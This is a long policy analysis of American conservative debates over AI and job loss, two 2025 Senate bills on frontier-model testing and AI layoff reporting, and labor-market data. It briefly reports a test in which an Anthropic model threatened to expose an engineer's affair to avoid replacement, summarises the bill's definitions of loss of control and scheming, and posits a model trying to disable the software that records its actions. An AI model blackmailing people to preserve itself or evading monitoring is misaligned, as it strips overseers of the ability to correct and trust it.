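Carlson has also talked about AI destroying humanity, usually separately from job loss. On Joe Rogan's podcast in 2024, he said people had a moral obligation to destroy AI if it was truly a threat to human life, and he suggested blowing up the data centers. When he interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2025, he pressed him on who had decided ChatGPT's moral values, and Altman conceded that many customer-support workers would lose their jobs. Carlson worried about driverless trucks because they would work as intended, and he didn't base his concern about jobs on the threat to humanity in any of these appearances.

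Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, came to the issue through states' rights. In May 2025 she voted for the House version of Trump's tax and spending bill, which would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. She said afterward that she had not known about that provision and would have voted against the bill because of it. She wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, and she invoked Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. That July she objected to Trump's plans for rapid AI expansion, saying that competing with China should not mean replacing human jobs on a mass scale. She went into more detail about losing control of AI than about jobs, which she listed alongside water supplies and the environment.

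Some conservatives who dislike regulation share the worry. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that a Bernie Sanders article about AI "sounds like something I could have written". In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, he shares Sanders's fears about mass displacement and Silicon Valley's power but doubts he would like Sanders's solutions. He proposes building constitutional protections such as free speech and due process into AI systems. Kendal also warns that the most important choices about the future may no longer be "made by people at all". That comes close to a warning about loss of control, but his safeguards target companies and governments that would use AI to manipulate the public.

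### Vance's case for augmentation

Vance answered the populists early, at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He promised that the administration would "always center American workers" in its AI policy and fight to ensure that AI made them more productive. He expected them to gain higher wages, better benefits and safer communities. He also warned European governments against excessive regulation.

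Vance developed the argument the next month at the American Dynamism Summit, a Washington conference run by Andreessen's investment firm. He presented himself as both a technologist and a populist, and tried to show that the two groups had a common enemy. In the speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Speaks at the American Dynamism Summit in Washington* (2025), he called cheap labor a "crutch", arguing that companies had less reason to invest in better machines at home if they could hire low-paid workers abroad or bring them in as immigrants. In this view, trade and immigration had held down wages, which technology would help to raise.

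Vance's main historical example was the automated teller machine. He said many people in the 1970s feared that ATMs would replace bank tellers, but that the machines made tellers more productive and more people now work in customer service in the financial sector than before. He also said there is "too much fear that AI will simply replace jobs", according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. Vance, a Catholic convert, cited a pope to support the principle that technology should enhance the value of labor and not supplant it.

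Vance's ATM example supports him for a few decades. ATMs allowed banks to run a branch with fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers did not fall. Then customers began banking by phone, and the number of tellers fell from more than half a million in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023. Vance was careful to refer to customer service in finance as a whole, which includes people who do quite different work, so his point offers little comfort to people who were tellers in 2010.

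Higher productivity also doesn't guarantee higher pay. Suppose AI lets an insurance clerk process a quarter more claims. Her employer could raise her wages, cut prices, keep the extra profit or employ fewer clerks. Vance's promise comes true only if she has enough bargaining power to get a share, or if other employers are competing to hire her. Unions and Hawley would answer that AI takes away this leverage. In Paris, Vance said the administration would fight for policies to secure the gains for workers, but he said little about what those policies were.

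He was more skeptical of a pause. In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he said he worried that if the United States stopped, China might continue, and Americans could end up subject to Chinese AI. This argument covers losing control by falling behind another country, but not what happens if neither country can control the systems it builds.

### The Action Plan, Sacks and the order on state laws

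The administration put the augmentation argument into policy in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan. The plan commits the government to a "worker-first AI agenda" and promises that AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it. Most of the agenda's measures concern training and data. Federal agencies are to prioritize AI skills in education and workforce programs, and the Treasury is to clarify when employers can provide AI training tax-free. Statistical agencies are to study AI's effects on hiring, displacement and wages, and a new research hub at the Department of Labor is to prepare for different scenarios.

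The plan also directs money to rapid retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. This is sensible, although it is hard to reconcile with the promise that AI will not replace them. The plan would not stop or delay layoffs, and it includes none of the bargaining rights that unions wanted. It separately calls for research on how AI systems work internally and how to control them, largely so that the military and intelligence agencies can rely on them, but does not connect that research to workers.

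Construction was the most concrete part of the administration's case on jobs. When Trump announced Stargate, a data-center venture led by OpenAI and its partners, in January 2025, he said it would create more than 100,000 American jobs almost immediately. The Action Plan called for training more electricians and heating and cooling technicians to build such sites. These jobs pay well, don't require a degree, and are in demand. But most of them end when the building is finished, and a working data center employs few people for its cost. Hawley replied at the National Conservatism Conference by asking whether displaced workers were supposed to sweep the floors of data centers. The construction jobs also go to different people, since a laid-off paralegal in Ohio is unlikely to become an electrician in Texas.

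David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, argued that the feared job losses had not appeared. In an August 2025 post on X, he wrote that apocalyptic predictions of job loss were as overhyped as predictions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. He reasoned that AI still needed people to give it instructions and check its results, so workers were more likely to lose out to someone who used AI better than to the software itself. This was a fair description of most AI tools at the time, but it holds for the future only if AI continues to need that supervision, and AI companies were already trying to build agents that could do without it. Sacks dismissed fears of job loss and of runaway AI together, on the grounds that progress had been slower than the alarmists expected.

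In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Its rationale was that companies could not compete with China while complying with fifty sets of rules. The order also called for a proposal to Congress that would override state laws. The proposal was to exempt laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI, but the listed exemptions did not include laws protecting workers.

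The order rejected Hawley's demand that Washington leave the states alone, and it endangered the laws that unions had won in state capitals after failing to get them from Congress. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and California's governor signed a ban on AI-only firing nine months later.

### From reassurance to "wage slaves"

Vance's tone became less consistent in the second half of 2026. The Atlantic had already reported in June that it was unclear how his views on AI and work would become policy. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted in The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026), was not surprised that the administration had no plan, because no country seemed to have a thought-out one.

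At the beginning of September, Vance told a Christian podcaster that there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted this with the administration's advocacy for deregulation and data centers. Two weeks later he rejected calls to slow AI down, saying Americans "should not be scared" and calling AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). People who make that charge usually mean that large companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks had accused Anthropic of much the same thing a year earlier.

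Democrats won the House and the Senate in November. In a December 1 speech at Samford University, a Christian school in Alabama, Vance said voters had seen too many Republicans as indifferent to their struggles. He said AI could bring "great prosperity" but also "extraordinary inequality of wealth". Cyprus Mail's *Vance lays out early 2028 pitch, signalling path beyond Trump* (2026) reported that he did not expect robots to take every job but warned that they "could turn us into wage slaves". In Paris he had expected AI to raise wages. He still denied mass displacement, but he now acknowledged that people could keep their jobs and lose out anyway.

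Other parts of the speech are in tension with this. Vance organized it around three lies that he said pervade politics. Talking Points Memo's *JD Vance Soft-Launches 2028 With a Gaslighting, Jesus-Inflected Speech* pointed out that he raised the fear of losing jobs to robots under the third lie, distraction. While people worried about a robot taking their job in the future, he said, the robot was trying to take away their free speech in the present. Vance was returning to censorship, the right's main complaint about technology before AI. Talking Points Memo and The New Republic, both left-leaning, found the speech hypocritical for a member of an administration so close to the industry. Even if Vance was hypocritical, workers might still be right to worry about either threat.

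Vance also said that God gave dominion over the earth to man and "not a machine", and that superintelligence would be fine on the condition that "man must be in control of the robots, not the other way around". He credited the administration with governing the technology accordingly. The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* places these remarks in the context of censorship. The White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so his reassurance covered today's chatbots as well as systems far more capable than people. He called on Congress to protect free speech but proposed no test of whether an AI system would obey. Trump has dismissed concerns that AI could be an existential threat.

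The administration has nevertheless created a Super Intelligence Force, headed by the former federal prosecutor Jay Clayton, to plan responses to "SI-enabled threats". Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*, an opinion column published in November, called this a good start but argued that retraining and supporting displaced workers deserve equal attention, with more money for community colleges.

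### The charge that job alarm serves Democrats

Not everyone in conservative media thinks the right should raise alarm about AI taking jobs. In February 2026 Wynton Hall, the social media director of the right-wing site Breitbart, argued there that such alarm was a Democratic strategy for the midterm elections. He said that frightening people about AI and work helps the party that offers them government protection and hurts the party in power.

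Hall has a point about incentives. An opposition party gains when voters feel insecure, and Trump's closeness to AI executives gave Democrats a convenient target. On the day of Hawley's speech in September 2025, Trump sat beside Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at a gathering nearby. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* contrasted that gathering with Hawley's attack down the street. Democrats already wanted many of the remedies for displacement, such as longer unemployment benefits and taxes on AI companies.

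Hall's argument is much weaker as an account of where the alarm came from. In 2018, Carlson wanted to ban driverless trucks. Kendal helped the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck write a 2023 book that warned of rapid automation. Bannon and Kirk both said in May 2025 that job loss would be a leading campaign issue, well before Democrats were running on it in the midterms. Hall could reply that these conservatives were unintentionally helping the other side, but that complaint is about the message's consequences and gives no reason to think the message is false.

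Democrats won the election, but voters' chief concerns included high prices and government corruption, according to The Straits Times' *Vance tells Republicans to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses*. Vance's own list after the election had four issues, including affordability and the war with Iran, but not AI. The election doesn't settle the matter, because a strategy can exist without deciding an election, and some voters who complained about affordability may have been thinking about their job prospects.

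By October, the conservative case against alarm over jobs had shifted the blame to tech executives. In *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions*, Hallas (2026) wrote for the Washington Examiner that AI's effect on jobs had turned out far better than forecast, even in industries considered sensitive to it, and cited experts who questioned the executives' pessimism. This argument is easier to test than Hall's because it depends on employment data rather than anyone's motives.

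### One forecast, three answers

In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but he gave no probability. Low unemployment in 2026 is evidence against the early end of that range, but it doesn't refute his forecast, which runs until May 2030.

Hawley treats the forecast as an admission by the tech industry. "That's what the tech titans openly tell us," he told the National Conservatism Conference. He would respond by reserving work for humans and making companies report when they replace workers with AI. Amodei told Axios that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage because they create economic value, and that losing this leverage would be frightening. Despite his tone, Hawley makes nearly the same argument about liberty, except that he blames people like Amodei. If the forecast proved wrong, Hawley would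 lose his most striking number but could still argue that AI companies have too much power.

Vance would dispute the number, arguing that ATMs did not eliminate bank jobs and that AI will mostly help people do more. The ATM example fits entry-level work badly, however. AI could make an experienced lawyer more productive by doing the research that a new associate used to do, and the associate would be displaced. After Samford, Vance might concede that an associate who does find work could be paid less, but he has not said what the government should do about it.

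Hall would ask who benefits from repeating the forecast, and he could point to Amodei's suggestion that the government might take perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it. A conservative could reasonably suspect that the prediction serves to justify the tax. But the associate's prospects don't depend on Amodei's politics, and Hall could make the same argument whether or not the forecast came true.

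The Axios article that carried the forecast also reported on a test of Anthropic's newest model. The model threatened to expose an engineer's extramarital affair after emails suggested that engineers were about to replace it. Kirk and Hawley repeated the jobs forecast but did not mention the blackmail.

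## Senate bills of 2025 on worker protection and frontier AI oversight

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, after populist conservatives and a major union both opposed it. That autumn Hawley joined Democrats on two bills. One would have the government test the most capable AI models for dangers including loss of control. The other would make employers report how many jobs they cut because of AI. Neither had become law by December 2026.

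### The 99–1 vote

Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted to keep a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans were passing the bill under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions unrelated to spending or revenue. According to Axios (2025), Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband, a move that backfired. Advocacy groups warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of a $42 billion broadband program as well as its share of the $500 million set aside for AI.

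Microsoft, Meta, and David Sacks and Michael Kratsios at the White House wanted the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters argued that it would help American companies compete with China.

Much of the resistance came from Republicans. Deseret News (2025) reported that 17 Republican governors asked the Senate majority leader to drop the provision. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, an early opponent, agreed with Cruz on a milder five-year version that spared state laws on child safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis attacked the deal on air for hours as "AI amnesty". Davis told The Verge, in an article that TechYes republished, that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying it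 could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

The Markup (2025) named the Teamsters among the opponents of the moratorium, along with the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. A moratorium could have blocked the state bills on human operators in trucks that the Teamsters were promoting. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, cited state laws on autonomous vehicles as one reason for it. Cruz also blamed a teachers union leader for the defeat, according to PBS.

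The count exaggerates the Senate's agreement. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium only after his compromise had collapsed, and the only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed Trump's whole budget bill. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators objected that their states already had useful AI laws and that the provision endangered internet grants. Job loss was not the main argument on the right. The vote shows that the two camps can block a measure they dislike for different reasons, without agreeing on what an AI law should contain.

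### Testing frontier models

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 in the U.S. Senate.

The bill covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an "advanced" AI system for commercial use. A system is advanced if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold only the largest training runs reach. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to enact it. That requirement protects companies from a sudden expansion of the rules, but the rules could miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing power.

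A developer would have to join a new Department of Energy testing program once it takes steps to start a training run. On request, it would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves). A developer that refused could not release the model, even as free open-source software, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

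The department would run classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its testers would try to break the model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would. The bill counts the following as adverse incidents, along with attempts to cause them:

- loss of control
- the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns the system into a weapon
- threats to critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems
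- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming, which means deceiving the people who run the system, for instance by hiding what it can do

The department would therefore assess damage to labor markets, among other harms. The wording is ambiguous, because "and" could mean that civil liberties, competition and labor markets must all be harmed at once. The sponsors probably meant any of them, since the bill also mentions labor markets in its opening statement and in its requirements for a report to Congress. The bill does not explain how testing a model in a classified setting would predict which workers employers will dismiss.

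The bill defines loss of control unusually broadly. The definition covers systems that subvert shutdown mechanisms or pursue goals their designers did not intend, but also any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". A support chatbot that grants a refund against company policy would therefore qualify, even if a manager could fix the problem in an hour. The department itself would have to separate such errors from the dangerous cases.

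The bill also sets no standard that a model must meet in the tests. A developer complies by taking part and supplying what the department requests, so it could legally release a model that the tests had found dangerous. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* accurately describes the bill as forcing developers to submit their models before release, but the bill does not require them to get permission to sell those models.

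Congress would decide on any stronger controls. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including standards and licensing, and update the plan every year. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

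### Counting AI layoffs

On November 5, 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report AI-related job impacts to the Department of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Private companies would report only if the department later required it by regulation, based on measures such as size or revenue.

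A layoff counts if it is "substantially due to the replacement or automation by artificial intelligence" of the worker's functions. The bill does not define "substantially". It sets no minimum number of layoffs, whereas the state laws in New York and California build on existing notice rules for mass layoffs. Employers would also report how many people they hired or were retraining because of AI, and how many recently occupied positions they decided not to fill because of it.

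The department would publish a summary every quarter, with the underlying data, on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website. Twice a year it would also analyze AI's net effect on jobs, and once a year it would summarize the whole year. The bill contains no penalty for employers who fail to report or report falsely.

Warner said the information would help make sure that AI "drives opportunity instead of leaving workers behind", according to Sen. Warner's office (2025). In the same release, Hawley repeated the unemployment figures from Amodei's forecast but attributed them only to "experts". The bill would not prevent any layoffs, and it is much milder than Hawley's proposals at the National Conservatism Conference.

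### One company under both bills

Suppose both bills are law and a publicly traded software company starts training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It plans to sell the model and use it for its own customer support. The Energy Department requests the weights and begins testing. If the company withheld the weights for 30 days, it would owe at least $30 million.

The testers find that the model sometimes tries to switch off the software that records its actions. They report this to the company as both loss of control and scheming, and recommend ways to contain it. Because the company has cooperated, it can release the model in April without following their advice.

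If a software company laid off 500 support staff in May and concluded that an AI model had taken over the work of 350 of them, while the other 150 lost their jobs because a large customer left, it would report 350 layoffs to the Labor Department by July 30. The department would publish the quarter's figures by August 29. The company would have to give its industry code, but not the workers' occupations unless the department asked for them, so the published figures might show that software companies cut jobs because of AI without showing that the jobs were in customer support. The bill would impose no fine if the company blamed all 500 layoffs on the lost customer.

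Neither bill would give the 500 workers advance notice, severance pay or retraining. The layoffs probably wouldn't affect the Energy Department's assessment either, since 500 jobs are too few to erode the national labor market. If thousands of the model's customers made similar cuts, the damage could be significant, but the numbers would go to the Labor Department, and the bills do not require the two departments to share what they learn.

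A company's duties under the bills also depend on what kind of company it is. A private developer, as OpenAI and Anthropic were when the bills appeared, would have to submit its model for testing but would not automatically have to report layoffs. A publicly traded bank that licensed the model and cut 500 jobs would have to report the cuts, but would have no duties under the testing bill unless it had substantially modified the model.

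### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Opponents of AI regulation complain about its cost to business. *Review*, a post on the testing bill by Chemical Facility Security News (2025), called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because companies that withheld information would face penalties. The post predicted that the scheme would become active regulation and noted that the bill provided no new funding. The lack of funding matters because the bill calls for the department to provide testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers. The prediction about regulation is less damaging, since the sponsors openly want the tests to inform permanent rules. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Hawley and Blumenthal argued in a September 2026 letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

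The reporting bill would affect many more employers but require much less of them. It would let the Labor Department collect the information through existing surveys, and reporting rules for private companies would have to be proportionate to company size. Even so, the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* warned that proposals of this kind could conflict with Trump's demand for a minimally burdensome national framework.

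A harder problem is identifying which layoffs AI caused. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviewed six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, including Hawley and Warner's, and questioned whether anyone can do this reliably. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, raised a similar concern about state disclosure rules, telling Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The federal bill could have the same problem because it does not define "substantially".

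Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who co-leads the House version, replied that uncertainty is the reason to collect the data, because nobody yet knows "when, how or to what extent" AI will change work. This is a fair answer to people who want to wait for better evidence, but it does not address employers' incentive to give a reason other than AI for job losses.

At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, said that data on young workers in fields exposed to AI looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). A count of layoffs alone would miss that. The bill's count of unfilled positions would catch some of it, but it covers only positions that someone held during the previous quarter, so a company that stopped creating junior jobs would have nothing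 to report. Palagashvili suggested linking business surveys to actual hiring and wages, which would depend less on employers' explanations.

The objection about China applies mainly to the testing bill, since counting layoffs does not slow research. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and many Republican senators have stressed competition with China. It is unclear how much delay the testing bill would cause. It does not make developers wait for results, but it also sets no time limit on the tests and does not define "participate". Giving the government copies of the most valuable models also creates a security risk, because Chinese spies would want to steal them.

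In their letter, Hawley and Blumenthal emphasized the danger from the AI systems themselves. They wrote that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt that such agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". This is a good reason to test models, but it does not settle how the United States should respond if China does not test its own.

### What became of the bills

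The testing bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz led. By mid-September 2026, almost a year later, its sponsors were still asking for a vote. Johnson signaled that the House would not act before its election recess, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate Senate draft that would go further than Hawley's bill by letting the government stop a release, but would also override state AI laws. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

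In October, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. At a hearing the week before, Hawley had said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wanted to hold companies accountable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world". He evidently supports controls on dangerous AI because he distrusts the companies, even though he is not convinced that the technology could cause a catastrophe.

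The reporting bill gained a House version in June 2026, sponsored by Jacobs, Nevada Democrat Steven Horsford, and James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam. Among several competing bills, one by Indiana Republican Jim Banks, with support from Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper, would add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

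Warner later introduced a weaker alternative with Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. Their Workforce Transparency Act would make reporting voluntary and forbid agencies from holding a company's refusal against it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. The bill would let the Labor Department go to court over deliberately false data, which the Hawley–Warner bill would not.

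In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, combined the two subjects in a draft called the Great American AI Act. Developers would have to publish plans for limiting catastrophic risk and submit to independent audits. The draft would also create a Labor Department research hub and protect workers who report AI concerns, according to *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, an analysis by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. In return, it would override state laws on AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

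Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. Unlike Hawley's bill, it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities and Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026).

A single senator can introduce a bill, and a co-sponsor from the other party shows that an alliance is possible, but not that it can win enough votes. Hawley's record is still some evidence against the crowding-out claim, because he pressed for a vote on the testing bill ten months after introducing the layoffs bill. His record gives little support to the gateway claim, because he introduced the testing bill first. In his 2026 letter, he justified that bill by citing hacking by AI agents and did not say that job losses had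 changed his mind.

Bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, expire and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee. Sanders, who has his own bill to ban superintelligence, expects to lead the committee that received the reporting bill. Democrats would still need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passed. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

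## Labor-market data and the credibility of job-loss warnings

Some warnings about AI and jobs are specific enough to check. By late 2026, the large losses they describe had not appeared in national employment figures. But young workers in occupations where AI can do some of the work had fallen well behind their peers, and economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

### Forecasts and their deadlines

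In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. According to Fortune (2026), he reaffirmed the forecast in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". A fair test would keep the original deadline of May 2030 rather than count five years from the essay, which would extend it to January 2031.

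The unemployment figure is easier to check. In October 2026, 7.1 million Americans were unemployed, or 4.1 percent of the labor force. A rate of 10 percent would mean about 17 million. People who repeat the forecast sometimes garble it. The UnHerd essay has Amodei saying that AI could drive unemployment "up 10 to 20%". Taken literally, that would raise the October rate to between 4.5 and 4.9 percent, which would be a mild downturn.

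The same essay quotes a much earlier deadline from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In early 2026 he predicted that AI would completely take over most white-collar work in 12 to 18 months, or by the summer of 2027 at the latest. He was predicting what AI will do, but employers could be slow to act on it.

The labor left's best-known job-loss estimate comes from Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee, which handles labor. Their October 2025 report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs in a decade, or about six in ten of the country's roughly 160 million payroll jobs.

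Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) called the Senate report a "ChatGPT-based analysis". According to OnLabor, a blog about labor law, the staff asked ChatGPT to estimate job displacement from catalogued job descriptions. FOX 29's *Senate report warns AI could eliminate 100M American jobs in next decade* reported that 15 of the 20 kinds of work considered could lose more than half their positions. Sanders publicized estimated losses of 40 percent for registered nurses, 47 percent for truck drivers and 89 percent for fast-food workers, and said he feared the total "may be an underestimate", as quoted in Information for Practice's *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025).

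Occupational exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A chatbot can guess this share from a job description, but its estimate leaves out what a hospital would pay to replace its nurses, whether patients would accept the change, and whether cheaper care would lead people to use more of it. Different wording in the question might also have produced a different estimate.

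Sanders's main point doesn't depend on the job-loss figure. His staff's report begins with the claim that since 1973, productivity has risen 150 percent and corporate profits more than 370 percent, while the average worker's real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week. Economists dispute how to measure such wage trends, but they can check the claim against existing records.

### The national employment figures

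Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, compared with a monthly average of 48,000 over the previous year, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026). Professional and business services, which includes many of the office jobs that feature in warnings about AI, added 70,000. CNA's *Dollar rallies on Fed rate hike expectations, safe-haven appeal* reported that new weekly claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in early December, the lowest in more than 57 years.

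The labor market's strength may be temporary. In *US labour market regains ground as job growth surges* (2026), Boston College economist Brian Bethune attributed much of it to federal spending and to nearly $12 billion in election spending. Pay also lagged behind prices. Average hourly earnings rose 3.1 percent in the year to October, while the inflation measure cited in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) rose 3.8 percent. These figures don't link the squeeze on pay to AI, but the squeeze helps explain why voters might feel insecure when jobs are plentiful.

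Even Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune contrasted his view with Amodei's, but both can be right, since the deadline in Amodei's warning was still years away.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, looked instead at the mix of occupations, which should change unusually fast if AI were displacing workers on a large scale. In October 2025 the lab compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after office computers and the internet arrived. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in the early internet years, and some of the shift had begun before ChatGPT. The lab used a monthly government survey of households, which works well for studying the whole economy but includes too few people to track small groups such as 23-year-old programmers.

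### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 AI-related job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026). Total announced cuts fell 41 percent, to 692,510. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German market report, stressed that these are plans, which companies may carry out over years or not at all. American employers normally lay off around 1.7 million people a month, so the eleven-month AI total amounts to less than 1 percent of all layoffs.

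The count also varies widely from month to month. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, though AI did not improve that much in a month. A few large announcements can move the total, and some describe plans that are years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its supply-chain staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 through automation.

Employers have several reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. A chief executive who credits AI can appear ahead of competitors and avoid admitting to falling sales or overhiring. Block's share price rose after Dorsey gave that explanation. A company that sells AI tools can also use its own layoffs to advertise them. Sometimes the explanation is true but misleading, as when a company cuts staff to pay for data centers, because AI led to the job losses without taking over the work.

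Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labor data did not support employers' claims. It cited advice from Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast that an employer's plan must name the work AI changes. Outsiders could use the same test, because when a company names the tasks it has handed to software, its former employees can confirm or deny the claim.

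Employers also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. An executive may mention it to impress investors but leave it off a government form, such as New York's layoff notice, to avoid attention from regulators and unions. So it's hard to know whether the Challenger count is too high or too low. The count also leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill.

### Young workers in payroll records

The most detailed evidence of displacement comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). The Stanford economists used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, from January 2021 to June 2026, to follow the same firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how much such models could speed up each task. They then compared employment with its level in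 November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

Employment across all ages rose about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. The economists found no evidence of widespread job displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. By June 2026, young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was about 19 percent lower than it would have been had it grown as fast as in the other three.

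The 19 percent is therefore a gap between two groups of young workers. A politician who says that AI has eliminated 19 percent of young people's jobs in these occupations overstates the fall by more than half and claims a cause that the economists say they cannot establish. The gap has widened from 15 percent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13 and 16 percent, but those came from a different calculation, so comparing 13 with 19 exaggerates the change.

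Some details do point toward AI. Employment declined mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to assist their work. The study based this distinction on records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap between more and less exposed occupations. One possible reason is that AI reproduces textbook knowledge better than knowledge gained on the job, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

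The economists also list reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT's release. It is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, perhaps partly because the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the update, they wrote that they do not consider any single study definitive.

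A steep fall among young workers could be real and still leave almost no trace in the national total. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a group makes up 2 percent of all employment and loses 19 percent of its jobs while everyone else's employment stays the same:

0.02 × 0.19 = 0.0038, or 0.38 percent of all jobs

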